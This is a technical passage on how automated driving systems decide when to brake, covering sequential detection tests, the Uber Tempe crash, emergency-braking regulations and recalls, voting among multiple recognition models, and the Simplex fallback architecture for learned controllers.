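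Waiting for consecutive warnings has another drawback when real hazards flicker too. If the monitor reports a real hazard in 90% of cycles, independently, eleven warnings in a row take 22 cycles on average, about twice the nominal one-second wait. Uber's hold was a fixed timer, so flicker could not prolong it, although flicker had already delayed its start.

### Sequential detection

Statisticians have a standard treatment of this trade-off in sequential detection, which concerns when to stop collecting evidence and act. In the 1940s Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test. After each observation *x*, the test adds the logarithm of how much likelier that observation is with a hazard than without one:

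$$S_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid \text{hazard})}{P(x_i\mid \text{no hazard})}$$

The monitor brakes when the sum reaches an upper threshold, dismisses the warning when it reaches a lower one, and otherwise waits for another cycle. If α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β that of a missed hazard, the thresholds are approximately

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

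For independent observations, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

Suppose a detector issues a warning in 90% of cycles when there is a hazard and in 10% when there is none. Each cycle with a warning then adds ln 9 to the sum, and each cycle without one subtracts ln 9, so the test only needs to track the lead, which is the number of cycles with a warning minus the number without. Raising the required lead by one makes a false alarm about nine times less likely and adds an average of 1.25 cycles when the hazard is real. A cycle without a warning reduces the lead by one but doesn't restart the count, so reaching a lead of eleven takes about 14 cycles, compared with 22 for eleven warnings in a row.

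Wald's test assumes that the hazard is either there from the start or not there at all. On a road, a hazard can appear at any moment. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, handles this by never letting the sum fall below zero:

$$C_n=\max\left(0,\;C_{n-1}+\ln\frac{P(x_n\mid \text{hazard})}{P(x_n\mid \text{no hazard})}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when *C* reaches a threshold *h*. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet stretch would push the sum so low that a new hazard would need many cycles to bring it back up. As *h* rises, the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to *h*. With the detector above, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 1.3 cycles of delay, which is 0.13 s at ten cycles a second, or 2.6 m at 20 m/s.

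A short delay is enough to check a detection only if each cycle brings new evidence. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a fault in some Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. The software reverts to a default setting that places the radar further left than it really is, so the truck may brake for a stationary object in the left lane. Every new radar reading contains the same offset, so more readings cannot expose the error. A camera could, because it doesn't share the radar's setting.

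Uber's design differed from a sequential test in two ways. Each time the label changed, it discarded the tracking history, which held several seconds of evidence that the woman was approaching the car's lane. It then waited a fixed second regardless of how strong the remaining evidence was or how little time was left. The best threshold falls as a deadline approaches, because certainty is useless once braking can no longer help.

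### The case for waiting

Needless hard braking can cause a crash when the driver behind is too close to stop. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their automatic braking could activate too early. TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026) lists 376 reports of the problem, including four rear-end collisions, with four injuries in all. There was about one crash per hundred reports, but the rate per needless braking is probably lower, since drivers are more likely to report an incident if it ends in a crash. Heavy trucks have a worse record. Land Line reports that a federal investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks had collected hundreds of reports of false activation, including 24 involving a crash and one involving a death.

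Uber had reason to worry about rear-end collisions. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not give the causes, so it is unclear how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

A hold makes driving safer overall only if it prevents more harm from rear-end crashes than it adds by delaying the brakes in real emergencies. False alarms may be far more common than emergencies, which favours waiting. But seat belts and crumple zones usually protect the people in a rear-end crash, and a pedestrian has neither. When nobody is close behind, a false alarm mostly just makes the passengers uncomfortable, so a car that monitors the road behind it could wait less when that road is empty. Uber's rule applied the same one-second hold regardless of the traffic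 behind.

The NTSB accepted part of the argument, writing that briefly suppressing a planned manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since false alarms are to be expected in a system under development. It objected to the combination of Uber's choices, each of which removed a safeguard that could have compensated for the others. Uber held back braking, ruled out braking merely to reduce an impact, switched off Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities, and relied on a single operator.

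### What Uber changed

Uber resumed tests on public roads in December 2018. It had shortened the hold in stages, checking the effect on false alarms, and then removed it. The car now braked in an emergency even if braking could only reduce the impact, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and it took into account that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber also put a second operator back in the car.

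Uber reran the Tempe data through software from September 2018. It reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 s before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 s before impact. The earlier braking came from better perception and prediction, since the old software would have begun braking only 1.2 s before impact even without the one-second hold.

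According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber also said that false alarms had not increased. The report notes that the company had made other technical changes at the same time, so the result does not isolate the effect of removing the hold. The tests took place at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed the car needs about 9 m to stop at 7 m/s², compared with 29 m at 45 mph, so its software can wait until an object is much closer before deciding whether to brake. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how often the car would have braked needlessly at the speed of the Tempe crash.

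### False braking in current rules and recalls

US regulators have since set limits on both errors in a standard for ordinary cars. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires automatic braking when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, at speeds up to 45.3 mph. The Tempe car was just within that range. The standard's definition of emergency braking includes braking to reduce an impact as well as to avoid one, while Uber's rule excluded braking that would only reduce an impact.

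*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, describes two false-activation tests. In these tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce, so a car can brake mildly without need and still pass. One test uses a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks, which reflects radar strongly but is safe to drive over. Two staged scenes can catch known causes of false braking, but they cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

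The standard is due to apply to new cars from September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed a two-year delay. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light. The 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* identifies the document as a notice of proposed rulemaking, though some trade outlets described the extension as settled.

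Carmakers object that the requirements would cause false braking. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to block the standard in early 2025. According to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, its head argues that without substantial changes the standard will make driving unpredictable and erratic. The association particularly disputes the requirement to avoid a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. Stopping distances are longer at such speeds, so the system must decide earlier, on weaker evidence. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, and the number of false brakings has to be weighed against that benefit.

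Carmakers can use recalls to correct false braking in cars already on the road. *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* quotes Hyundai as saying it had "conservatively tuned" the camera software to detect impending crashes. Hyundai's software update makes the car start braking at a time and a distance from the vehicle ahead that are closer to what drivers expect. Since the complaint was that the cars braked too early, the update presumably makes them brake later, which leaves less room to stop when the hazard is real.

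## Comparing the answers of two or three recognition models

Waiting for a warning to repeat removes few false alarms when wrong readings tend to come in a row. A second recognition model or a second camera can help more, if it doesn't make the same mistakes. When two models in an N-version system must agree, each comparison ends in a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer. Extra models can catch errors, but they also need more computing and may delay or withhold answers, so a fair comparison of designs has to count all these effects.

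### Performability

John F. Meyer's 1980 paper *On Evaluating the Performability of Degradable Computing Systems* dealt with computers that keep working at a lower level after a fault. It defined performability as the probability that a system reaches each possible level of performance over a given period. Engineers often condense this into a single number, the expected reward. They give every state *s* a reward *r* for the useful work the system does in it, and weight the reward by the probability π of being in that state:

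$$E[\text{reward}]=\sum_{s}\pi_s\,r_s$$

Suppose a car's perception computer works fully 98% of the time, runs in a degraded mode 1.5% of the time and is down for the remaining 0.5%. If the degraded mode is worth 0.6 of full operation, the expected reward is 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.6 = 0.989. A plain availability figure would be 0.995 or 0.98, depending on whether the degraded mode counts as working.

The same sum can score each cycle of an N-version system. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a cycle without an answer is a degraded state that scores somewhere in between, depending on what the machine does during that cycle. A car on an empty road loses almost nothing by relying on its last picture for another 0.1 s, but for the car approaching a crate 40 m away, the skipped cycle uses up 2 m of the 15 m it has to spare.

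### The parallel design and the shared design

In *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems*, Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida (2021) calculated how many comparisons two such designs can complete. Both designs take images from two cameras and give an output only when two predictions match.

The parallel design runs two models, one per camera, each with its own queue of waiting images. When one model finishes, it holds its result until the other has finished and the comparison unit is free.

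The shared design has only one model, which processes images from both cameras in a single queue. Once it has a result from one camera, it searches the queue for an image from the other camera and deletes any images from the first camera that come before it.

The study assumes that images arrive at random moments and that processing times follow an exponential distribution. With about 1.5 images per unit of time from each camera, the parallel design completed 1.4 comparisons per unit of time and the shared design completed 1.0. The parallel design never discards an image from its first camera, so its throughput equals that camera's rate, which was set to 1.4 in this calculation. Using twice as many models therefore raised throughput by about 40%.

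However fast its model was, the shared design completed comparisons at no more than two thirds of the rate at which each camera sent images. The limit comes from the random order of the images. After the first image, each new one has an even chance of coming from the other camera, so it takes two more images on average to complete a pair. Each pair therefore uses three images on average, one of which the design deletes. If each camera sends 1.5 images per unit of time, the two together supply three, which is enough for one comparison.

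Faster cameras can make up for the deletions, but only while the single model can keep up with the images. At 2.5 images per unit of time from each camera, the shared design reached about 1.6 comparisons, more than the parallel design did at the lower rate.

Real cameras usually take images at regular intervals. If the two cameras alternate exactly, each image's partner is next in the queue and the shared design deletes nothing. The one-third loss therefore comes from irregular arrivals, which a designer can avoid by synchronising the cameras.

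### Throughput and response time

In *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023) built both designs on small computers and tested them on image classification. The shared design had the shorter average response time, although the parallel design had the higher throughput in the queueing study. The shared design also limited the extra energy that a second input requires.

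The two rankings are compatible because throughput counts completed comparisons, while response time measures how long each one took. The parallel design gains throughput by keeping surplus images in a queue, where they become outdated. In the queueing study, up to 50 images from the second camera could wait. When that camera sends 1.5 images per unit of time and the first sends 1.4, the queue fills up. By a rough calculation, it would hold about 36 images on average, and each would wait about 26 units of time. For cameras that send about 15 images a second, that is 2.6 s, so the car would compare a new image with one taken 50 m further back. It would have to discard old images to avoid this.

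The deletions also make the shared design's average response time look better. A deleted image produces no answer, so it isn't counted in the average, and removing it from the queue shortens the wait for the images behind it.

Wakigami and colleagues also found that a log-normal distribution fits real inference times better than the exponential distribution assumed in the queueing study. Under an exponential distribution, very short times are the most likely, and about one run in ten takes less than a tenth of the average. A neural network does much the same arithmetic for every image, so its times cluster around a typical value with a tail of slow runs, as in a log-normal distribution.

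The choice of distribution matters most for the parallel design, which always waits for the slower of its two models. With exponentially distributed times, that wait averages 1.5 times the mean of one model, but it is close to 1.0 times the mean if the times hardly vary. This may be why the parallel design responded faster in the measurements than in the simulation. The shared design responded more slowly in the measurements than in the simulation, but its average response time was still shorter than the parallel design's.

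For a car about to brake, the age of each answer usually matters more than the number of answers per second. Ten comparisons a second are of little use if each describes the road as it was two seconds ago.

### Voting when errors coincide

A vote among three models gives a wrong answer when at least two of them err. If each model errs with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote errs with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. At *p* = 0.05, the vote's error rate is 0.7%, about a seventh of a single model's 5%.

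Models often err on the same images, however, because an image that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, describe this with a factor α, the chance that a second model errs when the first does. Two given models then err together with probability α*p*, and all three with probability α²*p*. The probability that two given models err while the third is right is the difference, α*p*(1 − α). There are three such pairs, so the vote errs with probability

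$$F=3\alpha p(1-\alpha)+\alpha^2p$$

With *p* = 0.05 and α = 0.3, the error rate after voting is 0.0315 + 0.0045 = 3.6%. Voting therefore removes 28% of the single model's errors, compared with about 86% if the models' errors were independent.

| α | Vote among three errs | Compared with one model at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (independent) | 0.7% | 85% fewer errors |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | 72% fewer |
| 0.3 | 3.6% | 28% fewer |
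| 0.5 | 5.0% | No gain |
| 0.75 | 5.6% | 13% more |
| 1 (identical) | 5.0% | No gain |

Under the formula, the vote is worse than a single model when α is above 0.5. The vote fails whenever any two of the three models err together, and at that level of overlap this happens more often than a single model errs.

Two simplifications make the formula pessimistic. It treats any two errors as the same wrong answer, but two models that misread a sign in different ways cannot outvote a third that reads it correctly. It also assumes that once two models have erred, the third errs with the same probability α, although on a difficult image the third is more likely to err than that. For a given overlap between pairs, more errors shared by all three models mean fewer images on which exactly two err, and so fewer wrong votes in total.

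Models can have a high α without sharing any code or training data. Suppose 90% of scenes are clear and 10% are foggy, and each model misreads 1% of the clear scenes and 41% of the foggy ones. Each model then errs 5% of the time. Even if the models err independently within each kind of scene, the second errs in about 34% of the cases where the first does, because most of the first model's errors occur in fog. Voting among three such models cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.03% in clear scenes, but only from 41% to 37% in fog.

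### The cost of a skipped answer

Two models that disagree have no majority, so a system with only two usually answers when they agree and gives no answer when they don't. With *p* = 0.05 and α = 0.3, both models err in 1.5% of cycles, and in the worst case they give the same wrong answer. Exactly one errs in 2*p*(1 − α) = 7% of cycles, and the system then gives no answer. In the remaining 91.5% of cycles, the answer is correct. This design gives fewer than half as many wrong answers as the vote among three, but also fewer correct ones.

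Performability shows which design is better once a designer has set a penalty for skipping a cycle. In the table, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fraction of that for a skipped cycle. A correct answer has a reward of 1, so a skipped cycle with a penalty of 0.3 has a reward of 0.7.

| Cost of a skipped cycle | One model | Two that must agree | Three that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | **0.985** | 0.964 |
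| 0.1 | 0.950 | **0.978** | 0.964 |
| 0.3 | 0.950 | **0.964** | **0.964** |
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.950 | **0.964** |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.915 | **0.964** |

Under the formula, two models perform as well as three when the penalty for a skipped cycle equals α, which is 0.3 here. When the first two models disagree, the controller skips the cycle. Adding a third model breaks the tie and avoids the skip, but it selects the wrong answer with probability α. Skipping is therefore better if its penalty is less than α times the penalty for a wrong answer.

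A similar rule applies to choosing between one model and two. For every wrong answer that the second model prevents, the system skips two cycles, one in which only the first model was wrong and one in which only the second was. Two models are therefore better than one only if a skipped cycle is less than half as harmful as a wrong answer, whatever the values of *p* and α.

Treating every skip as equally harmful is a simplification, because skips in a row are worse than scattered ones. Disagreements can persist, just as missed detections do. If each one has a 90% chance of continuing into the next cycle, it lasts ten cycles on average. At ten cycles a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 20 m in that time without a new answer. The first skipped cycle may do almost no harm, while the tenth may be as harmful as a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues note that safety-critical systems usually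 limit the number of consecutive skips. The fallback can take over when the models' disagreement reaches that limit.

### How often different versions fail together

The idea of running several versions and comparing their results comes from conventional software, where engineers hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 by having 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program without communicating. On a million test inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*).

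Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs largely by themselves. They combined 23 language models with five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Out of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The task asks for the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle, because the smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter.

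Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. It works well against one unusually bad program. One such program failed 10,469 times, which was more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs easily outvote it. Voting does little against a mistake that many programs share. Nearly a third of the groups of three failed on at least one input, and those groups failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419.

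*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss over 224 programming problems and twelve language models. The share of fully correct solutions rose from 88% for one program to 90% for a vote among three and 91% for a vote among five. A vote among three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and a vote among five achieved 44%. When the same language model wrote all three programs, the vote achieved only 27%. For comparison, the three recognition models with *p* = 0.05 and α = 0.3 achieve about a third of the possible improvement.

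In that study, using different language models helped most, changing the programming language helped only slightly, and changing the instructions given to a model made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs. These results concern written programs, so they don't give an α for cameras and object detectors.

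Nagao and Machida provide more direct evidence from simulated driving images. One detector, YOLOv8n, got 80.6% of objects right. Adding a second detector with a different architecture raised the share that at least one detector got right to 90.4%. Adding an older detector from the same YOLO family raised it to only 84.5%, the same as feeding YOLOv8n images from a second camera 30 cm to the side.

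These figures give an estimate of α. The first detector gets 19.4% of the objects wrong. The second architecture also gets about half of those wrong, so its α is about 0.5. For the second camera or the related model, α is about 0.8. These estimates are rough because a second detector adds false detections of its own, which changes the number of objects counted.

At α = 0.5 the voting formula predicts no gain from a majority vote among three models, and the measurements are consistent with this. Nagao and Machida tried all 35 combinations of three out of seven detectors and scored them by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects, false detections and the position of the boxes. The best majority vote scored 0.571, below the 0.588 of the best single detector. Four detectors reached 0.609, but under a looser rule that accepted an object if at least two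 of the four found it.

We can use the same estimates to compare the parallel and shared designs. In the table, we assume that each model is wrong on 5% of images, α is 0.5 for two models and 0.8 for two cameras, and the first camera sends 100 images.

| Design | Correct | Wrong | Models disagree | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | 95 | 5 | – | 0 |
| Parallel | 92.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
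| Shared, images in random order | 62.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 33.3 |
| Shared, cameras taking turns | 94 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Compared with one model, the parallel design loses 2.5 correct answers and avoids 2.5 wrong ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. With images in random order, the shared design loses 32 correct answers and avoids 2.3 wrong ones, so it is worth using only if one wrong answer does more harm than about 14 correct ones do good. If the cameras take turns, the shared design loses only one correct answer for each wrong one it avoids, but it still catches only a fifth of the errors.

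### Periodic restarts

So far each model's error rate has been treated as fixed, but a fault or an attack can raise it during a drive. Wen and colleagues therefore place each model in one of three health states. A healthy model makes only its normal errors. A compromised model still answers but errs more often, for example because one of its weights has changed in memory. A non-functional model has stopped answering.

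The voting rule depends on how many models still answer. With three, the system needs two matching answers. With two, both answers must match, or the system skips the cycle. With one, the system accepts that model's answer.

A model that stops answering is easy to notice and restart, but a compromised one is harder to detect because it keeps answering on time. The design therefore also restarts one randomly chosen model at regular intervals, which Wen and colleagues call proactive rejuvenation. A restart reloads the model from a protected copy, which repairs corrupted weights and can remove an intruder. It does not fix errors that the model learned in training unless the system loads a different model.

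To estimate the error rates, the researchers trained three image classifiers on photographs of German traffic signs. They then overwrote one randomly chosen weight in the first layer of each with a random value between −10 and 30. They selected faulty versions of similar accuracy, which had an average error rate of 24.0%, compared with 6.3% for the healthy classifiers. They calculated α = 0.37 from the test images on which the healthy classifiers erred together.

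They put these values into a mathematical model of the whole system. A healthy recognition model becomes compromised after 1,523 s on average, and a compromised one stops working after another 1,523 s. A restart takes half a second. The table gives the published scores, which are expected rewards over all the health states.

| System | Restart only after a model stops | Also restart one model every 300 s |
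|---|---|---|
| One model | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two models | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three models | 90.3% | 95.3% |

One model with timed restarts scored higher than three models without them. Without timed restarts, a model spends about half its time compromised, because nothing repairs it until it stops. Restarting a single model every 300 s cuts that share to about 9%. Each restart makes the model unavailable for half a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m. With several models, the others keep working during a restart, but a system with only two is left with one model and nothing to check its answers. Letting restarts take up to 3 s made little difference to the scores, but restarting less often lowered them noticeably.

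The benefit depends heavily on the assumed time to compromise, which is only about 25 minutes. Wen and colleagues took this figure from earlier research and say such values are hard to estimate. It might be realistic for a determined attacker, but random hardware faults are so rare that, if they were the only threat, almost every timed restart would interrupt a healthy model.

The scores for three models also contain an apparent error. The paper gives a reliability of 98.9% for three healthy models, but the voting formula gives 94.7% with the same inputs. For three compromised models, the paper gives 92.7% instead of 79.9%. Its version of the formula for these two states multiplies one term by the error rate twice. As a result, three compromised models appear more reliable than two healthy ones with one compromised, which is implausible. Correcting both values lowers the score for three models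 without timed restarts from 90.3% to about 86%, so two models still score higher than three, by a wider margin.

### When two versions beat three

Two models do so well in this comparison because the score counts a skipped cycle as a success. With both classifiers healthy, the published reliability is 97.7%. The pair answers correctly in 89.7% of cycles, skips 7.9% and answers wrongly in 2.3%. If a skipped cycle counted as a failure, two models would do worse than one, which is right 93.7% of the time. With α = 0.37, two healthy models beat three only if a skip is less than 37% as bad as a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues warn that their ranking does not hold where skipping is unsafe.

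*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024) describes such a case in an earlier driving test by the same group. A car in the CARLA simulator used one, two or three object detectors, and some detectors had a randomly corrupted weight. The car followed another vehicle along a single lane, starting close behind it. Two detectors agreed on an object if they gave it the same label and their boxes overlapped by more than 80%. If too few agreed, the car received no new information and kept its speed.

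| Detectors in the car | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 of 30 |
| One faulty | 27 of 30 |
| Two healthy | 0 of 10 |
| One healthy, one faulty | 13 of 20 |
| Two faulty | 9 of 10 |
| Three healthy | 0 of 10 |
| Two healthy, one faulty | 0 of 20 |
| One healthy, two faulty | 12 of 20 |
| Three faulty | 8 of 10 |

When one detector was faulty, the car with two detectors crashed in 13 of 20 runs and the car with three never crashed. The two-detector car could not use its healthy detector's answers unless the faulty one confirmed them, so it kept driving towards the vehicle ahead. Skipping an answer was at least as dangerous here as using a wrong one, because its crashes came earlier (around frame 65 on average) than those of a car that relied on a single faulty detector (around frames 89 to 119).

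The car with two faulty detectors out of three still avoided a crash in 8 of 20 runs, and its crashes came much later, around frame 300. Two detectors with different faults rarely produce the same wrong box, so they seldom form a false majority. One of them probably sometimes agreed with the working detector, which gave the car a correct answer to act on.

The test covers one short route, and each configuration had only ten runs. With no crashes in 20 runs, the true crash rate for two healthy detectors and one faulty one could still be as high as 14%. Wen and colleagues also did not count the extra computing time of three detectors, which in a car would use up part of the time budget. Still, the difference between 13 crashes and none is too large to be due to chance.

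The result also depends on what the car does when its detectors disagree. Keeping its speed is a poor choice close behind another vehicle. If the car slowed down gently instead, a skip would be less dangerous there, and two detectors might be enough. But if healthy detectors disagree in 7.9% of cycles, a car making ten decisions a second would slow down needlessly up to 47 times a minute, unless it waited for a disagreement to persist.

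## Simplex, a simple controller standing by

The car that kept its speed whenever its two detectors disagreed had no safer behaviour to switch to. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides one. Its original purpose was to let engineers test new and complex controllers on safety-critical machines (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, 2026).

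In a Simplex system, a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the machine. A simpler fallback runs alongside it, and engineers have proved that this fallback can keep the machine safe from every state in its recoverable set. A monitor switches control to the fallback before the machine leaves that set. Learned controllers suit the high-performance role because they often perform well but are hard to prove safe.

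### The switching rule

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable set *R* as the largest set that meets two conditions. It contains no unsafe state, and whenever the fallback acts from a state in *R*, the next state is also in *R*. If *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the machine carries out command *a* in state *s*, β(*s*) is the fallback's command and *U* is the set of unsafe states, then

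$$s\in R\;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in R,\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing$$

A machine that enters *R* under the fallback's control therefore stays safe for as long as the fallback runs. In every control cycle, the monitor computes the state that the learned controller's proposed command would lead to and releases the command only if that state is still in *R*. Checking only the current state is not enough, because one bad command could take the machine out of *R* before the next check.

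Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply this rule. The monitor can shrink *R* by the greatest distance the state can move in one cycle and switch as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. This needs almost no computing, but it also overrides harmless commands. If the machine behaves predictably, the monitor can instead simulate the proposed command for one cycle. If it doesn't, the monitor has to compute every state the machine could reach, which usually takes the longest.

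A simulated rover in the same study drives at up to 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The fallback has to stop it at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, plus 0.01 m to allow for parts of the obstacle that stick out between the sensors' lines of sight. At full speed, the rover is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away. It covers 0.08 m in each 0.1 s cycle, so the monitor lets it drive straight at an obstacle only if the obstacle is at least 0.49 m away.

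This calculation assumes that the monitor decides instantly. Suppose it starts a check every *T* seconds and each check takes *c* seconds. As with any periodic check, up to τ = *T* + *c* can pass before the monitor acts on a danger, so the machine must still be recoverable after that time, whatever the learned controller does in the meantime. The worst it can do in a car approaching a crate is accelerate. If the car accelerates at up to *b* and brakes at *a*, the monitor has to switch at a distance of

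$$D_{switch}=v\tau+\tfrac12 b\tau^2+\frac{(v+b\tau)^2}{2a}$$

Take a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s², accelerates at 3 m/s² and runs a check every 0.1 s. The monitor has to switch 27.8 m from the crate if the check is instant, and 33.4 m from it if the check takes 0.2 s. The car would cover 4 m of the extra 5.7 m at its present speed, and the rest allows for acceleration.

### A pendulum and a rover

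Nesti and colleagues built Simplex for two real machines. In each, both controllers run on a single chip, which a hypervisor divides into two isolated parts. A hypervisor is software that runs several operating systems side by side, each with its own processor cores, memory and devices. One part runs the neural network under Linux. The other runs the fallback, the monitor and the code that operates the motors, so a crash or break-in on the Linux side cannot reach the motors directly. Using one chip saves space, weight and power compared with separate computers, but both parts stop if the chip fails. Three members of the team have ties to the firm that makes the hypervisor.

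The first machine is a Furuta pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and the controller has to balance a pole that swings freely at the arm's end. The learned controller is a network with only 769 parameters, which the researchers trained in simulation, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. The state *x* consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. No formula gives the exact recoverable set, so the researchers used a method by Seto and Sha to fit the largest ellipsoid they could inside it:

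$$x^{\top}Px<1$$

The left-hand side is an instability index, which is 0 when the pole is upright and at rest and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor switches to the fallback when the index reaches 1, and back to the network only when it falls below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the deviation, the fallback has to bring the pole to within about a third of the distance to the edge before the network resumes control. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching.

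The table gives the times from 10,000 measurements.

| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Computing the instability index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Choosing the controller | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Whole loop, including the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

Each cycle of the control loop lasts 4 ms (4,000 µs). Computing the index and choosing the controller take at most 3.5 µs of that, because the researchers calculated the matrix *P* beforehand. A switch takes longer to reach the motor than the check takes to run, because the monitor runs only every 2 ms and the control loop only every 4 ms.

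The network's slowest response came within 24 µs of the deadline. Ten thousand cycles cover only 40 seconds of balancing, so a longer run could well produce a late command. The monitor also switches to the fallback if no fresh command arrives.

In the main test, someone pushed the pole hard. The network's commands drove the pendulum towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which brought the pole back towards upright before the network resumed control. Nesti and colleagues present one recorded run of this and report none with the fallback switched off, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not measure how many falls it prevents. A pendulum test also cannot show what a learned controller adds, because the linear fallback can balance the pole by itself.

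The researchers left out the prediction one cycle ahead because computing time was short and they expected the ellipsoid to be much smaller than the true recoverable set, which would leave a margin. The omission caused no failure in their tests. They also simulated the fallback from states along the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no failures. They acknowledge that such sampling cannot guarantee that every state inside the ellipsoid is recoverable.

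The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives along a 20 m corridor with two bends. Ten times a second, its monitor receives lidar distances straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, and it uses them to define three zones. In the outer zone the fallback limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and in the middle zone to 1 m/s. In the inner zone it stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The researchers drove the rover towards a wall at its top speed of about 3 m/s to confirm that the zones left enough room to brake. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle. At 1 m/s the rover covers 10 cm in that time.

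They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 m/s. The fallback repeatedly limited the speed, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. But the researchers had kept the safety zones at the rover's sides small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s, a limit the attack removed. The rover then relied on the fallback to slow it in time near the side walls. The test at full speed towards a wall ahead did not cover this.

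### A stored plan for when a check overruns

Engineers often cannot prove a fallback safe in advance, because no direct method exists for many machines with nonlinear behaviour. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace this proof with checks made while the machine is running. In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command, and the fallback follows it with a series of commands meant to bring the machine to safety. The monitor simulates the whole plan and accepts it only if the machine stays safe throughout and ends in a state it can hold indefinitely, such as standing still.

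The machine carries out the first command of an accepted plan, and the monitor stores the rest. If the monitor rejects the next plan or runs out of time to check it, the machine continues with the stored commands.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 28.5 m from a crate, and each cycle lasts 0.1 s. The learned controller proposes to keep going for one more cycle, and the fallback adds full braking after that. The car would travel 2 m during the cycle and 25 m while braking, for a total of 27 m, so the monitor accepts the plan. One cycle later the car is 26.5 m from the crate, and the same proposal would still need 27 m. Whether the monitor rejects the new plan or is still checking it, the car follows the stored plan, brakes at once and stops 1.5 m short of the crate.

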